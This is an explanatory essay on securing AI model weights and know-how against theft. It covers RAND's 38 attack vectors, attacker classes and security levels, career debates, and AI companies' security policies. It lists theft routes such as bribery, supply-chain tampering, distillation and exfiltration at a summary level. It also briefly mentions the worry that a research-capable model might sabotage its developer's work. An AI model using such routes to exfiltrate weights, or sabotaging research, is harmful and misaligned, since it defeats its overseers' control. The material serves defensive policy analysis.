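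A reader who had worked at two of the largest technology companies doubted that anyone could keep out a hostile state. The reader believed that truly secure infrastructure would need hardware designed and made in-house, software mathematically proven correct, and a rule that every change be approved by more people than could plausibly be spies on the staff. Even the largest companies fell short of this, because they trusted Intel and AMD not to compromise the chips they supplied. The reader thought a small company could get 80 to 90 per cent of Google's practical protection by using Google's business products and simple laptops, and that going further would slow careful developers down and let careless ones overtake them.

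In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky argued that making theft harder is worthwhile even if a state could still succeed. The thieves might need several more months, by which time the owner could have a better model, and they might also bungle the operation or get caught. A delay of a few months matters little, however, if progress is so slow that the stolen model would still be among the best a year later.

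Another reader of Ladish and Heim objected that very little AI capabilities research spreads through espionage. That was a fair point about ideas in 2022, when the leading companies still published many of their methods. It applies less to model weights, because a rival working from a published paper still has to pay to train a model, and stolen weights would remove that cost.

A third comment raised a problem for the 2019 argument about races. If a thief can wipe out the advantage of an expensive model, companies have less reason to pay for one, so better security could encourage them to spend more. In the title of a March 2026 post, listed on the EA Forum's *Information security* page, David Mathers also warns that stronger protection for weights might encourage racing. Somebody replied to the 2022 comment that film studios spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that are easy to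 copy. Later investment supports that reply. Fear of theft can't have held companies back much, because by 2026 they were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in AI even though theft remained a serious risk.

### Information security becomes a priority path

80,000 Hours took nearly four years to give security careers its strongest recommendation. In June 2020, it linked to Zabel and Muehlhauser's post in a list of promising ideas beyond its "priority paths", the careers it ranks highest. It published a full review of information security careers in January 2023 and made the field a priority path that April. *Why we're adding information security to our list of priority career paths* reported that AI laboratories often described these jobs as very important but hard to fill. It also cited a US government forecast that employment of security analysts would grow by 35 per cent between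 2021 and 2031, and noted that anyone who trained for the work would have valuable skills even without a job at an important organisation.

The official forecast is good news for people who want a stable career, but it is less clearly good for AI safety, because banks and hospitals that need more security analysts would compete with AI laboratories for the same people. The laboratories' own statements are more relevant, although employers with vacancies have an interest in attracting more applicants.

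Jarrah Bloomfield, who wrote the January review, was less enthusiastic about some of the jobs. Bloomfield warned that many organisations have security staff mainly to satisfy regulators, and that it is not uncommon for specialists to realise they are making little difference. Small organisations can often afford only one specialist, who needs to know a bit of everything and must persuade colleagues to put up with extra steps in their work.

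A reader of the review asked why these organisations couldn't hire ordinary professionals and explain how their needs differed. The reply described a company with altruistic goals that had done so. It told its contractors that it wanted to protect its mission, and they wrote a security policy that urged staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. In another case, the head of security at a large technology company suggested that AI laboratories buy insurance against a breach, which would compensate the laboratory but wouldn't help anyone harmed by a stolen model.

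The reader took these stories to mean that a small consultancy could teach contractors what mattered, in which case the field needed only a few specialists. Another commenter thought each organisation should have its own head of security, with the power to make decisions and responsibility for getting them right. Both stories are anecdotes, but they show why the consultants Open Philanthropy tried could be competent and still not meet its needs.

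### Did the field need more security specialists?

In May 2024 a mentor who posts on the EA Forum as Jarrah, apparently the Bloomfield who had written the career review, objected that too many people now wanted to retrain as security specialists. Jarrah had often advised people in cybersecurity and IT against leaving their careers to become machine learning researchers. The new recommendation had led people with other technical skills to ask how to move into security, and Jarrah wanted many of them to stay in their careers too.

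According to the mentor, organisations that work on AI risk need people who can build and run cloud systems, including those they use to test models. This work also helps security, because experienced engineers who understand the fundamentals build systems that are easier to secure. An organisation with an IT team and one security specialist would probably be safer than one with a whole security team and no other technologists. The mentor still thought that the community needed security experts, citing personal experience rather than a count of vacancies. In an interview republished by 80,000 Hours, Nova DasSarma, who worked at Anthropic, had similarly said that infrastructure skills were "super in demand" and that fewer people competed for those jobs than for general software jobs.

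80,000 Hours had changed its advice by 2026. In its new guide, *AI security*, it strongly prefers people who already have professional security experience, because they can learn what they need to know about AI much faster than an AI specialist can learn security. The guide reports that shortages are worst in infrastructure security, verification (checking that AI developers keep to agreements) and hardware, and that the field has far more junior than senior people.

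This partly supports the mentor's objection, since infrastructure is on the list and newcomers are not what the field lacks most. But an expert in infrastructure security is still a security specialist. The guide departs more sharply from the 2019 plan to teach security to people who cared about catastrophic risks. That plan made sense with ten years to carry it out. 80,000 Hours now considers the problems too urgent to wait for people to retrain, so it favours recruiting established professionals, as the sceptical commenter suggested in 2019.

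### The forecasts, seven years on

Zabel and Muehlhauser's ten-year forecast runs until June 2029, and nobody has published a census of security experts who work on catastrophic risks. The best available figure is a count of vacancies. In March 2025, 91 of the 825 jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board were related to information security. That exceeds the higher forecast of 75, but the forecast was for experts, and the 91 jobs ranged from junior to senior. Some may also have had little to do with catastrophic risks.

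In 2026 both of the main government bodies that test advanced AI had full-time vacancies. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* advertised a senior post at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, paying $121,785 to $187,093. The job title, "Cyber Offense Specialist", suggests work on attacks more than on protecting laboratories. Britain's AI Security Institute wanted a senior security engineer to build systems for managing risk, according to Effective Altruism. In September, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, said on the EA Forum that it was hiring for its internal security team.

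80,000 Hours names 18 employers in AI security, not counting funders, and four of them are large AI companies. Those 18 would need an average of between one and two security experts each to pass 25, and between four and five each to pass 75. The total excludes participants in working groups, such as the one behind the draft standard for RAND's highest level of protection, because they are not in full-time posts. Demand has almost certainly passed 25, about three years early. It has probably passed 75 as well if every engineer who protects an AI company's weights counts, whatever their motives. If only people who took the job to prevent a catastrophe count, there is no way to tell.

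Pay is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2018. 80,000 Hours was surprised to find that even nonprofits and small companies in AI security can now pay about as much as other security employers.

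## RAND's report on protecting model weights

In 2023, the year 80,000 Hours made information security a priority path, RAND published an interim report on how AI companies could stop people from stealing model weights. Its five authors included Jason Matheny, then RAND's president, and Sella Nevo, who ran a RAND centre on biological threats and emerging technologies. In VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, Nevo said the main worry was future models, which could plausibly matter a great deal for national security within two years.

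RAND announced the final version of its report on 30 May 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists 38 ways to steal a model, sorts attackers into five classes and describes a level of protection for each class. Earlier writers had said that AI companies needed very strong security, and RAND tried to specify how strong it needed to be and against which attackers.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

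Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people. Eight were senior security staff at leading AI companies, and six held other senior posts there. Six were government officials who specialised in information security, and six were prominent security experts from industry. Four were independent experts who had once worked at a leading AI organisation, and two studied insider threats, meaning attacks by a company's own staff. At least 22 were security specialists. Open Philanthropy had failed to hire even one such specialist, but RAND only needed to interview them. The interviewees who agreed to be named included Chris Inglis, the first US National Cyber Director, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano.

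The authors collected possible attacks from published sources and from the interviews. They kept an attack if they found evidence that someone had used it successfully against a real system, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely, or if several experts testified to real cases that were not public. They call the resulting 38 routes attack vectors.

| Category | Attack vectors | What the attacker exploits |
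|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised code | 4 | Software flaws that let an outsider give a machine commands |
| Existing credentials | 4 | Passwords and keys that belong to real users |
| Undermined access control | 4 | Weaknesses in the system that decides who gets in |
| Bypassed security | 3 | Badly configured machines and less secure copies |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Flaws in machine learning software, or the model's own answers |
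| Data and networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from hardware, routes into disconnected networks |
| Physical access | 7 | Anything from an unattended device to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Equipment, code and information held by suppliers |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribes, extortion and spies who apply for jobs |

One unguarded route is usually enough for a thief, and better software won't help against an engineer who takes a bribe.

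The experts then estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each attack against a hypothetical average technology company with ordinary protection. They scored the likelihood from 1 (up to 20 per cent) to 5 (more than 80 per cent), in steps of 20 percentage points. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker directly closer to the weights, even if reaching them required further attacks. Deceiving staff scored 3 for amateurs and 5 for criminal syndicates. Getting a spy hired scored 1 for every attacker except states, for which it scored 3 in a standard operation and 5 in a top-priority one.

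These scores are less exact than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks, and some gave ranges or verbal opinions. Nevo and colleagues describe the results as a conceptual "center of mass" of opinion, not a mathematical average. They treat a score of 1 as "likely infeasible", although it covers chances of success of up to 20 per cent. Each score refers to a single operation, so five independent attempts at 20 per cent each would have about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once.

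Some attacks scored above 1 only for states, and a company that has prepared for criminals may never have considered them. The number of these attacks is unclear. The report gives it as about a dozen in its summary and eight in the main text, but its table of scores contains nine.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class, or "operational capacity", by the people, time and money behind an operation and by what the attackers start with.

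| Class | People and time | Budget, up to | Starting advantages | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, existing access | Crime syndicates, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
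| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | State infrastructure and legal cover | Many intelligence agencies and state-backed groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | Access that a state has built up over decades | The few operations that leading states care about most |

The classes describe operations, so one agency can run operations in more than one class. RAND estimated that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

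OC3 awkwardly combines the crime syndicate with the disgruntled researcher. The researcher has far less money and hacking skill but may already have access to the weights. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

Each security level is a set of measures meant to stop the matching class of attacker, but the protection is less certain at the highest level. A system at SL1 "can likely thwart" amateurs, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority state operations.

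### One file at five levels

Suppose a company has just trained a model and stored the weights in a two-terabyte file. At SL1, it keeps the file inside its own systems, encrypts it as best it can and records who opens it. The computers are in a cloud provider's data centre. Staff log in with a password and a second proof of identity, and they update their software fairly often. These measures keep out amateurs, including people who send the same crude attack to thousands of targets, but they do not yet stop a researcher from keeping a copy on a laptop.

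At SL2, the company stores the weights only on servers, not on laptops. It manages the encryption keys in a dedicated system and keeps track of every copy of the weights on its network. People who work with the weights need a physical security key to log in. Outside reviewers test the defences, and someone qualified is always available to deal with a break-in. Unlike SL1, SL2 keeps out a skilled professional who spends a few weeks looking for an easy target. Most of these measures are good practice for any technology company. They include the "promotion of a security mindset" by management, the attitude that Yudkowsky wrote two dialogues about. The report lists 167 measures across the five levels.

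A dishonest employee could still steal the weights at SL2, because RAND doesn't count insiders among the attackers that level must stop. SL3 is meant to stop both insiders and crime syndicates. The company reduces the number of people who may work with the weights, and gives the rest a software interface that lets them use the model but makes the weights hard to copy. Sensitive actions need more than one person's approval. The security team looks for unusual behaviour and sets up decoy systems to expose intruders. It also checks suppliers of everything from software to air conditioners. An elite outside team, with access to the designs and code, tries to break in.

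SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, so that a thief who gets through one still faces the other. Yudkowsky's seven keys on one disk would not have counted as seven layers, because they were not independent.

States can stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about, so at SL4 the company builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. A model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, for example, copying two terabytes would take about 230 days, even if the thief had the whole connection. The experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them incredibly useful and compatible with normal business, while others thought they wouldn't work and would severely harm legitimate use.

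The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it, so that someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. They thought it would greatly improve security, though in mid-2024 it wasn't ready for everyday use with large models. The company at SL4 also bans personal devices near the weights, vets its investors and occasionally tests its employees' integrity. It has four independent layers of security, and its security team can refuse to compromise when other departments object. These measures should keep out most standard operations by intelligence agencies.

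At SL5, RAND hopes to keep out a leading state that has made the weights one of its few top priorities. The company keeps the weights on a completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers, and supervises everyone with physical access. It makes its own hardware and software or buys them from extremely reliable suppliers, and it provides personal protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material. The model takes the same time to produce every answer, because differences in timing can leak information. If a critical system fails, engineers may not connect an outside device to find the fault, even if customers have to wait longer as a result. In total, SL5 has eight independent layers of security.

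### A scale that other people could cite

RAND gave each security level a short name, a definition of the attacker and a list of measures that an outsider could ask about one by one. This made its levels easier to promise and check than the grades Yudkowsky had set out in 2017. A company could hardly promise its customers that "a little brother could not steal the secrets", and a funder would have struggled to check whether a company had reached his "adequate" grade.

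In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, Lahav and Nevo explained how the security levels help policymakers without technical training. They can tell a company that it is at SL3, which roughly means safe from criminals but not from states, and ask it to reach SL5, the level needed for protection against China. They don't need to know which encryption system the company should buy.

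Companies also needed a scale for security. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published policies that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. RAND pointed out that security was a critical part of such policies, but that they contained no concrete plans for it. RAND offered its security levels as a rough blueprint, and companies later cited them in their commitments.

RAND did not specify which level any particular model needs. This made the scale more useful, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what SL3 means. RAND did list eight urgent priorities for leading AI companies, including keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and running programmes against insider threats. It thought companies could achieve most of the eight within about a year and reported that they had not yet fully done so.

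Advocates soon used the levels to assess companies. The essay *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* placed most AI companies at SL2 or SL3 and argued that they would need SL5 to protect their models from the most capable states. It estimated that this could take five years of research and a massive investment, which companies had little incentive to make on their own. These ratings were the essay's own judgement, since RAND's report did not grade any company. But the levels made such judgements more useful, because a claim that a company is two levels short is easier to dispute than a claim that its security is bad.

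RAND's security scale doesn't oblige companies to meet its higher levels. In another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked at seven sets of security rules in US industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They described four ways to improve security at AI companies. In the strictest, Congress would require developers of high-risk models to meet standards that include protection against attacks by states, with inspections and penalties. In the loosest, companies would regulate themselves and cooperate with the government where they wished. The researchers expected this approach to cost companies least and to produce uneven security.

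The report also didn't say how much each level would cost. Lahav said that many AI companies were concerned about the cost of SL3, SL4 or SL5, and that he and Nevo had done only some preliminary analysis. A funder could use the report to see which measures a company lacked, but not which of them would buy the most protection for a million dollars.

### How far to trust the levels

RAND called its lists of measures preliminary and did not want them used as a formal standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed more deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some believed that the SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker, while others believed that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also insisted on limiting access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others considered unnecessary or impossible.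 The scale is therefore less reliable as a guide to stopping states, the attackers that worried AI safety writers most, than as a guide to threats companies already know how to handle.

RAND also did not measure how well the levels work, for instance by comparing break-ins at companies with and without the measures. This would be very hard to do for attacks by states, because national security experts told Nevo and colleagues that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. In their talk, Lahav and Nevo gave the example of Van Eck, a researcher who showed in 1985 that an outsider could learn what a computer was doing from the electromagnetic radiation it gives off. Many states had been using such emissions since the Second World War. If states have comparable secrets today, no public list of attacks will include them, and RAND accepted that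 it may therefore have underestimated the threat.

RAND also assumed, in defining its classes of attacker, that skill is expensive. It gave amateurs a score of 1, and lone professionals a 2, for finding and exploiting unreported software flaws. Anthropic's Mythos Preview can now find and exploit such flaws, so an attacker with a similar tool could have a syndicate's abilities on an amateur's budget. RAND marked seven of its scores as likely to change very rapidly, but not its scores for this kind of attack.

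One of the seven was distillation, in which someone trains a copycat model on the answers another model gives its users. Protecting the file does not prevent it. RAND gave OC3 attackers, who include industrial spies, a 20 to 40 per cent chance of success. Within a year, OpenAI claimed that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used distillation to create its well-known model. Even if OpenAI was right, a single case is compatible with RAND's estimate. But it suggests that a company could spend heavily on guarding its weights and still lose much of what made them valuable.

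### Can anyone reach SL5?

In 2024, RAND wrote, "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It did not believe a company could use off-the-shelf products and standard methods to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, even though RAND had excluded measures that would need novel research. It thought development might take five years and advised companies to start soon.

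One participant in an online argument about AI safety plans wanted companies to reach SL5 by the time AI made AI research ten times faster. The participant took SL5 to mean that a top-priority Chinese attack would have an 80 to 90 per cent chance of failing over two years. A sceptic who had once worked in formal security replied that nothing could protect a file in use that well, and that RAND had omitted several standard spying techniques.

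The sceptic also doubted that any company would accept the rules on isolation and suppliers. In the sceptic's experience, clients would ask for a high level of assurance, reject the only way to get it, install something much weaker and then pretend it was equivalent. RAND's list seemed to show the beginnings of this, because it includes "strict limitation of external connections to the completely isolated network", and a completely isolated network would have no external connections. The sceptic would rather have prepared for the consequences of theft, but expected companies to resist that too, because they would have to admit that their defences would probably fail.

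One reply is that SL5 is a lower standard than this. It requires stopping only most operations by the strongest attackers in RAND's report, which have at most about 1,000 people and $1 billion. It was not meant to stop a state that wanted the weights as much as its own survival. The sceptic accepted this correction about the definition but still thought the goal unreasonable.

RAND gave a more substantial reply in August 2026 with *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, which describes buildings designed solely to run finished models at SL5. The design divides each system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, which let information flow in only one direction. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check that the rules for passing data between the parts work as intended. RAND now believes that developers can build such centres with proven technologies.

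The design's drawbacks support part of the sceptic's case. The centres would have limited connections to the outside world, fixed software and tightly restricted entry. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. They would not protect a model during training or while researchers experiment with it. RAND was still urging others to begin detailed design and build prototypes, so it has not yet shown that a working centre can withstand an attack by a state.

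The sceptic is probably right about a company that offers one model to millions of customers and changes its software every week. RAND has the better argument for a government that needs a model for a few sensitive tasks and can tolerate the inconvenience. Most AI companies fall between these cases. They could adopt only the SL5 measures that don't hurt business, but RAND warned that strong protection against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere. The people who later drafted an SL5 standard had to work out which measures a company could accept.

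### Protecting what people know

Even if nobody can copy a company's weights, a rival may still learn how the company made them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues published RAND's study of this problem on 20 July 2026. They kept 38 attack vectors from the earlier framework and added six. Four of the new vectors involve watching or talking to people: surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading over someone's shoulder and coaxing information out of staff. The other two are former employees and training data that an attacker has altered to make a model reveal secrets.

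Know-how is harder to protect than a file, partly because it can be very small. The speed limit that would delay a two-terabyte file for 230 days would let a useful paragraph through instantly. Even the most valuable ideas can be small. Participants in the study thought the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was simple enough to have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

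Know-how also exists in many places. A company can require that weights stay on a few servers, but the method for training a model may be in code, internal documents, slides, messages and the memories of everyone who worked on it. Engineers need to know it to do their jobs, and outsiders may be able to work out part of it by studying the finished model.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research finding that better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year, so a thief who is two years behind could save a great deal of computing power by stealing these methods. The thief would still need computers, data and good engineers to use a stolen method, whereas stolen weights are ready to run. But the weights are a single model that will become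 outdated, while a good method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards.

The study's five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, use the same classes of attacker and add to the measures for weights. ISL1 is mostly ordinary computer security. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. ISL3 formalizes this restriction with compartments, access lists, labels on documents and a ban on personal devices for AI research. At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, some rooms are soundproof and the company may plant false details in documents to trace leaks. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments or take the work home, and the company may provide living quarters on site.

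A company can choose different security levels for different assets. It might protect its weights at SL4 and its methods at ISL2 if it thinks spies are more likely to go after the weights. The authors take no position on which ideas a company should keep secret, and note that people disagree strongly about whether society gains or loses when methods that improve AI in general become widely known.

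The evidence comes from 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and from eight interviews. Experts with an intelligence background mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential against states, while some with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that they were worth the money. Hardly any participants represented the people who would have to work under the rules, with one person listed for AI research and one for AI safety, although the authors acknowledge that researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The study is therefore more informative about how secrets leak than about how much research a company would lose by protecting them.

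### Who paid for the 2024 report

The one-sentence funding statement in *Securing AI Model Weights* credits "gifts from RAND supporters" without naming them. The authors separately thank eleven people for help with "editing, reviewing, and strategic thinking", including Open Philanthropy's Holden Karnofsky, Matheny, and Lennart Heim, who had co-written the 2022 appeal for better security.

The acknowledgments show that Karnofsky, a founder of the field's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, was interested enough in the report to help with it before publication. They don't show that Open Philanthropy paid for it or that he suggested the subject. They also don't separate the people who discussed strategy from those who corrected the text, so it is unclear whether he influenced the conclusions.

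Open Philanthropy gave money to RAND in these years. In their 2025 study, which came from the same RAND centre as the weights report, Mitch and colleagues list Open Philanthropy's gifts "for research at RAND's discretion" among their sources of funding, alongside other gifts and RAND's own income. They add that donors have no influence over findings. Similar gifts plausibly helped to pay for the weights report, but no public statement confirms it. If they did, Open Philanthropy's money reached information security because researchers at RAND chose the subject, not because the funder had set aside a budget for it.

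## AI companies' security promises and the incidents that tested them

AI companies began promising to protect model weights almost a year before RAND published its final report. On 21 July 2023, seven of them, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the White House. They agreed to invest in cybersecurity, guard against dishonest staff, and limit access to unreleased weights to people whose jobs required it. They did not name the attackers they meant to stop, and the commitments set no penalty for failure.

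Anthropic went further on 19 September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It required Anthropic to move up a level once a model became capable enough, and not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. If its security engineers fell behind, the company would have to hold back a product. On paper, this gave the engineers some of the authority that Yudkowsky's fictional expert had demanded in 2017.

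OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its own framework. To prevent exfiltration, the company promised security "appropriately tailored" to any model with high or critical risk, but it did not say how strong that security would be.

### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic kept all its models at ASL-2, which includes defences against opportunistic theft, until May 2025. A model could trigger ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with an ordinary science degree make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or if it could do all the work of a junior AI researcher. Under the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy or store such a model once it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model didn't need stronger ones.

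The ASL-3 standard covers both misuse of a model by customers and theft of its weights. On theft, it commits Anthropic to being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In its report on meeting the standard, Anthropic counted criminal gangs, terrorists, politically motivated hackers and corporate espionage teams among these attackers. It also included states that attack many targets indiscriminately, but not states that single out Anthropic.

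Under ASL-3, Anthropic promised to guard against "basic" insiders, who have no access to the systems that process weights, but not "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can ask for it. ASL-3 is therefore weaker against insiders than RAND's similarly named SL3. RAND designed SL3 to stop disgruntled employees who already work with the weights, most of whom Anthropic excluded.

Anthropic had added this exclusion on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the standard. It had previously excluded only insiders whom a state had recruited or coerced. In its version history, Anthropic (2026) calls the change a minor revision. The company reasoned that a weapons disaster was more likely to come from many users bypassing a model's safeguards than from theft, and that the few employees who could steal a model added little to the risk. If a model could do AI research, the company was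 more worried that the model would sabotage its work.

The argument about weapons is plausible, since a lone terrorist would probably find it easier to trick a chatbot than to recruit an Anthropic engineer. The argument about research is weaker, because a rival that stole an automated researcher could use it to catch up even if the model never sabotaged anyone.

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). According to *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic had not established that the model needed this level but could no longer easily rule that out, and it wanted to test and refine the protections before depending on them. It had put more than 100 security controls in place.

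Most of Anthropic's security measures were good practice at any security-conscious company. An employee who wanted to access the model weights had to log in with a physical key, give a reason and get time-limited approval from a second person. Staff computers would run only approved programs. Engineers had to cryptographically sign changes to important code, and some changes needed extra reviewers. Anthropic also set up decoys to expose intruders, and its October 2024 plans had included fake model weights.

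The most unusual control, which RAND had also described, limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Abnormal outgoing traffic would also alert the security team, which could block it. Anthropic called its limits preliminary and hoped eventually to set them so low that a thief who had broken through the other defences would still struggle to copy a model unnoticed. Setting the limits had already forced its engineers to find out where data was leaving the company's systems, which helped them detect other attacks.

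Anthropic had expected ASL-3 to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. When it activated the standard, 5.2 per cent worked in security or "security-adjacent" roles. That barely met the target, but it was a large change from 2022, when Jeffrey Ladish and one colleague were the whole security team, both part-time.

### Two outside assessments

In February 2024, after leaving Anthropic, Ladish gave the talk published as *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. He praised the work of Anthropic's security team, which had grown to a few dozen people, but thought most companies were two or three levels short of the security they would need against a determined state.

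His main argument was that SL5 would cost so much that a company paying for it would fall behind rivals that didn't. He guessed, with little confidence, that it would take about a third of an AI company's budget. He thought commercial incentives might be enough to reach SL3, and perhaps SL4 at some companies, but not SL5.

Ladish therefore wanted governments to take part, even though he worried about giving them too much control over AI. A company can hire people to attack its systems, but those testers are less skilled than the best state hackers and can't legally do everything a state would, such as planting spies on the staff or tampering with a supplier's products. Without help from people who know how states attack, a company would struggle to tell whether it had reached SL5.

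He also warned that a complex project is only as secure as its weakest partner. The intellectual property behind the F-35 fighter had cost the United States more than $50 billion, yet Chinese hackers stole many of the plans by breaking into less secure contractors and working their way to others. AI companies that rent computers from other firms face a similar risk.

In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the website LessWrong, argued that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to withstand corporate espionage teams. Anthropic sent copies of Claude's weights to many data centres that belonged to Amazon and Google, and it had just announced that Microsoft would host Claude too. All three companies had reason to want a competitor's model. Habryka argued that if a senior executive at one of them ordered a theft, the company's own spies could get almost unlimited physical access to the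 machines and copy the weights from a machine's memory.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, replied that the company applied ASL-3 in every cloud environment and had made no exceptions, but said he couldn't discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, who had moved from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic, replied that the May 2025 change had put the whole scenario out of scope. In his view, anyone with authorised access to the weights was an insider, including people at a partner company.

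Habryka and the people he consulted had taken "insider" to mean an Anthropic employee. He thought Karnofsky's reading might raise the number of excluded people from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000. Karnofsky doubted that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access. But the policy's wording covered anyone with access to *systems that process* weights, a much larger group than people allowed to use the weights themselves. Karnofsky said he had asked around and still wasn't sure why Anthropic had worded it that way.

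Another participant rejected Habryka's technical premise, pointing out that Amazon has designed its servers so that no employee, however senior, can read a customer's data. An outside security firm reviewed the design and found no gaps that would undermine the claim. Habryka replied that attackers have a long record of defeating such protections once they have unlimited access to the hardware. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on the measures data centres would need to withstand a physical attack, many of which weren't standard practice.

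Habryka's reading fits the wording better, but a theft of this kind was unlikely. He estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would think an attempt worth the risk in the next year. Karnofsky was mainly worried about terrorists and thought Anthropic only needed to keep out most opportunistic attackers. That may be a sensible aim for a model with Opus 4's abilities, but Anthropic had promised more. Another commenter doubted that the company could achieve even this if the exclusion covered many of its engineers, because criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account.

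### The 2026 rewrite

After the exchange, Karnofsky thought the policy was probably too detailed. Anthropic replaced it with a complete rewrite on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Anthropic plans to keep or improve its ASL-3 protections, but it recommends stronger security for the industry. Once a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, or automate the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks its developer would probably need security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Anthropic does not promise to reach that level by itself.

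Anthropic explains this as a collective action problem. If one careful company stopped to build defences while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Ladish made a similar argument about incentives, but he used it to argue for government involvement, while Anthropic also uses it to limit what it will promise alone. Anthropic still promises to delay development in some cases, for example if it has a clear lead over competitors in building a highly capable model.

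Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI as thezvi, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had kept almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models beyond a promise to make a good argument for safety, and that it would decide for itself what counted as one. Habryka had long considered the old security promises unrealistic, so both he and Mowshowitz could see the rewritten policy as confirming their doubts that the company would bind itself.

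Anthropic now publishes its security plans as goals in a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*. In the October 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) aims to complete a strong majority of a list of security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also says its models could plausibly automate the work of large research teams as early as the start of 2027. If that happens and the improvements take until July, Anthropic will have a model that warrants SL4 months before it finishes them, and finishing them would not necessarily bring the company to SL4.

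Anthropic intended two research projects to prepare it for the strongest attackers. According to its *Previous goals* (2026), in May the company postponed the first stage of one, a small imitation of a highly secure research laboratory, so that staff could work on general improvements first. At the time, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to find out how much they would slow researchers down, but had done little of the planned work on physical security. The other project checks that a model's answers come from a particular set of weights, so that the company can tell if someone has secretly altered or replaced the model. The check has already caught one rare, harmless fault.

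Anthropic has since confirmed part of Ladish's case. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said its protections do not cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with new chains of software flaws, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a personal security blog. Anthropic added that no leading developer could stop such attackers. It listed ten controls on its weights but withheld the caveats to six, and readers cannot tell which six. Withholding them is reasonable because a list of weaknesses would help a thief, but it makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the company is keeping its promises.

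### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and RAND's levels

The three leading American companies use RAND's scale in different ways.

| Company and version | What triggers stronger security | Use of RAND's levels |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Help with biological or chemical weapons; automated research | Recommends SL4 to the industry, promises ASL-3 |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | "High" ability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or improving AI | None |
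| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Critical abilities in weapons, hacking, manipulation or AI research | SL2 to SL4, depending on the ability |

Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale most directly. It recommends SL2 for models that cross its thresholds for weapons and hacking, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could automate it. Despite using the scale, its framework is less strict than Anthropic's for models that could help people make weapons. Anthropic promises to withstand criminal syndicates in that case, which SL2 is not designed to do.

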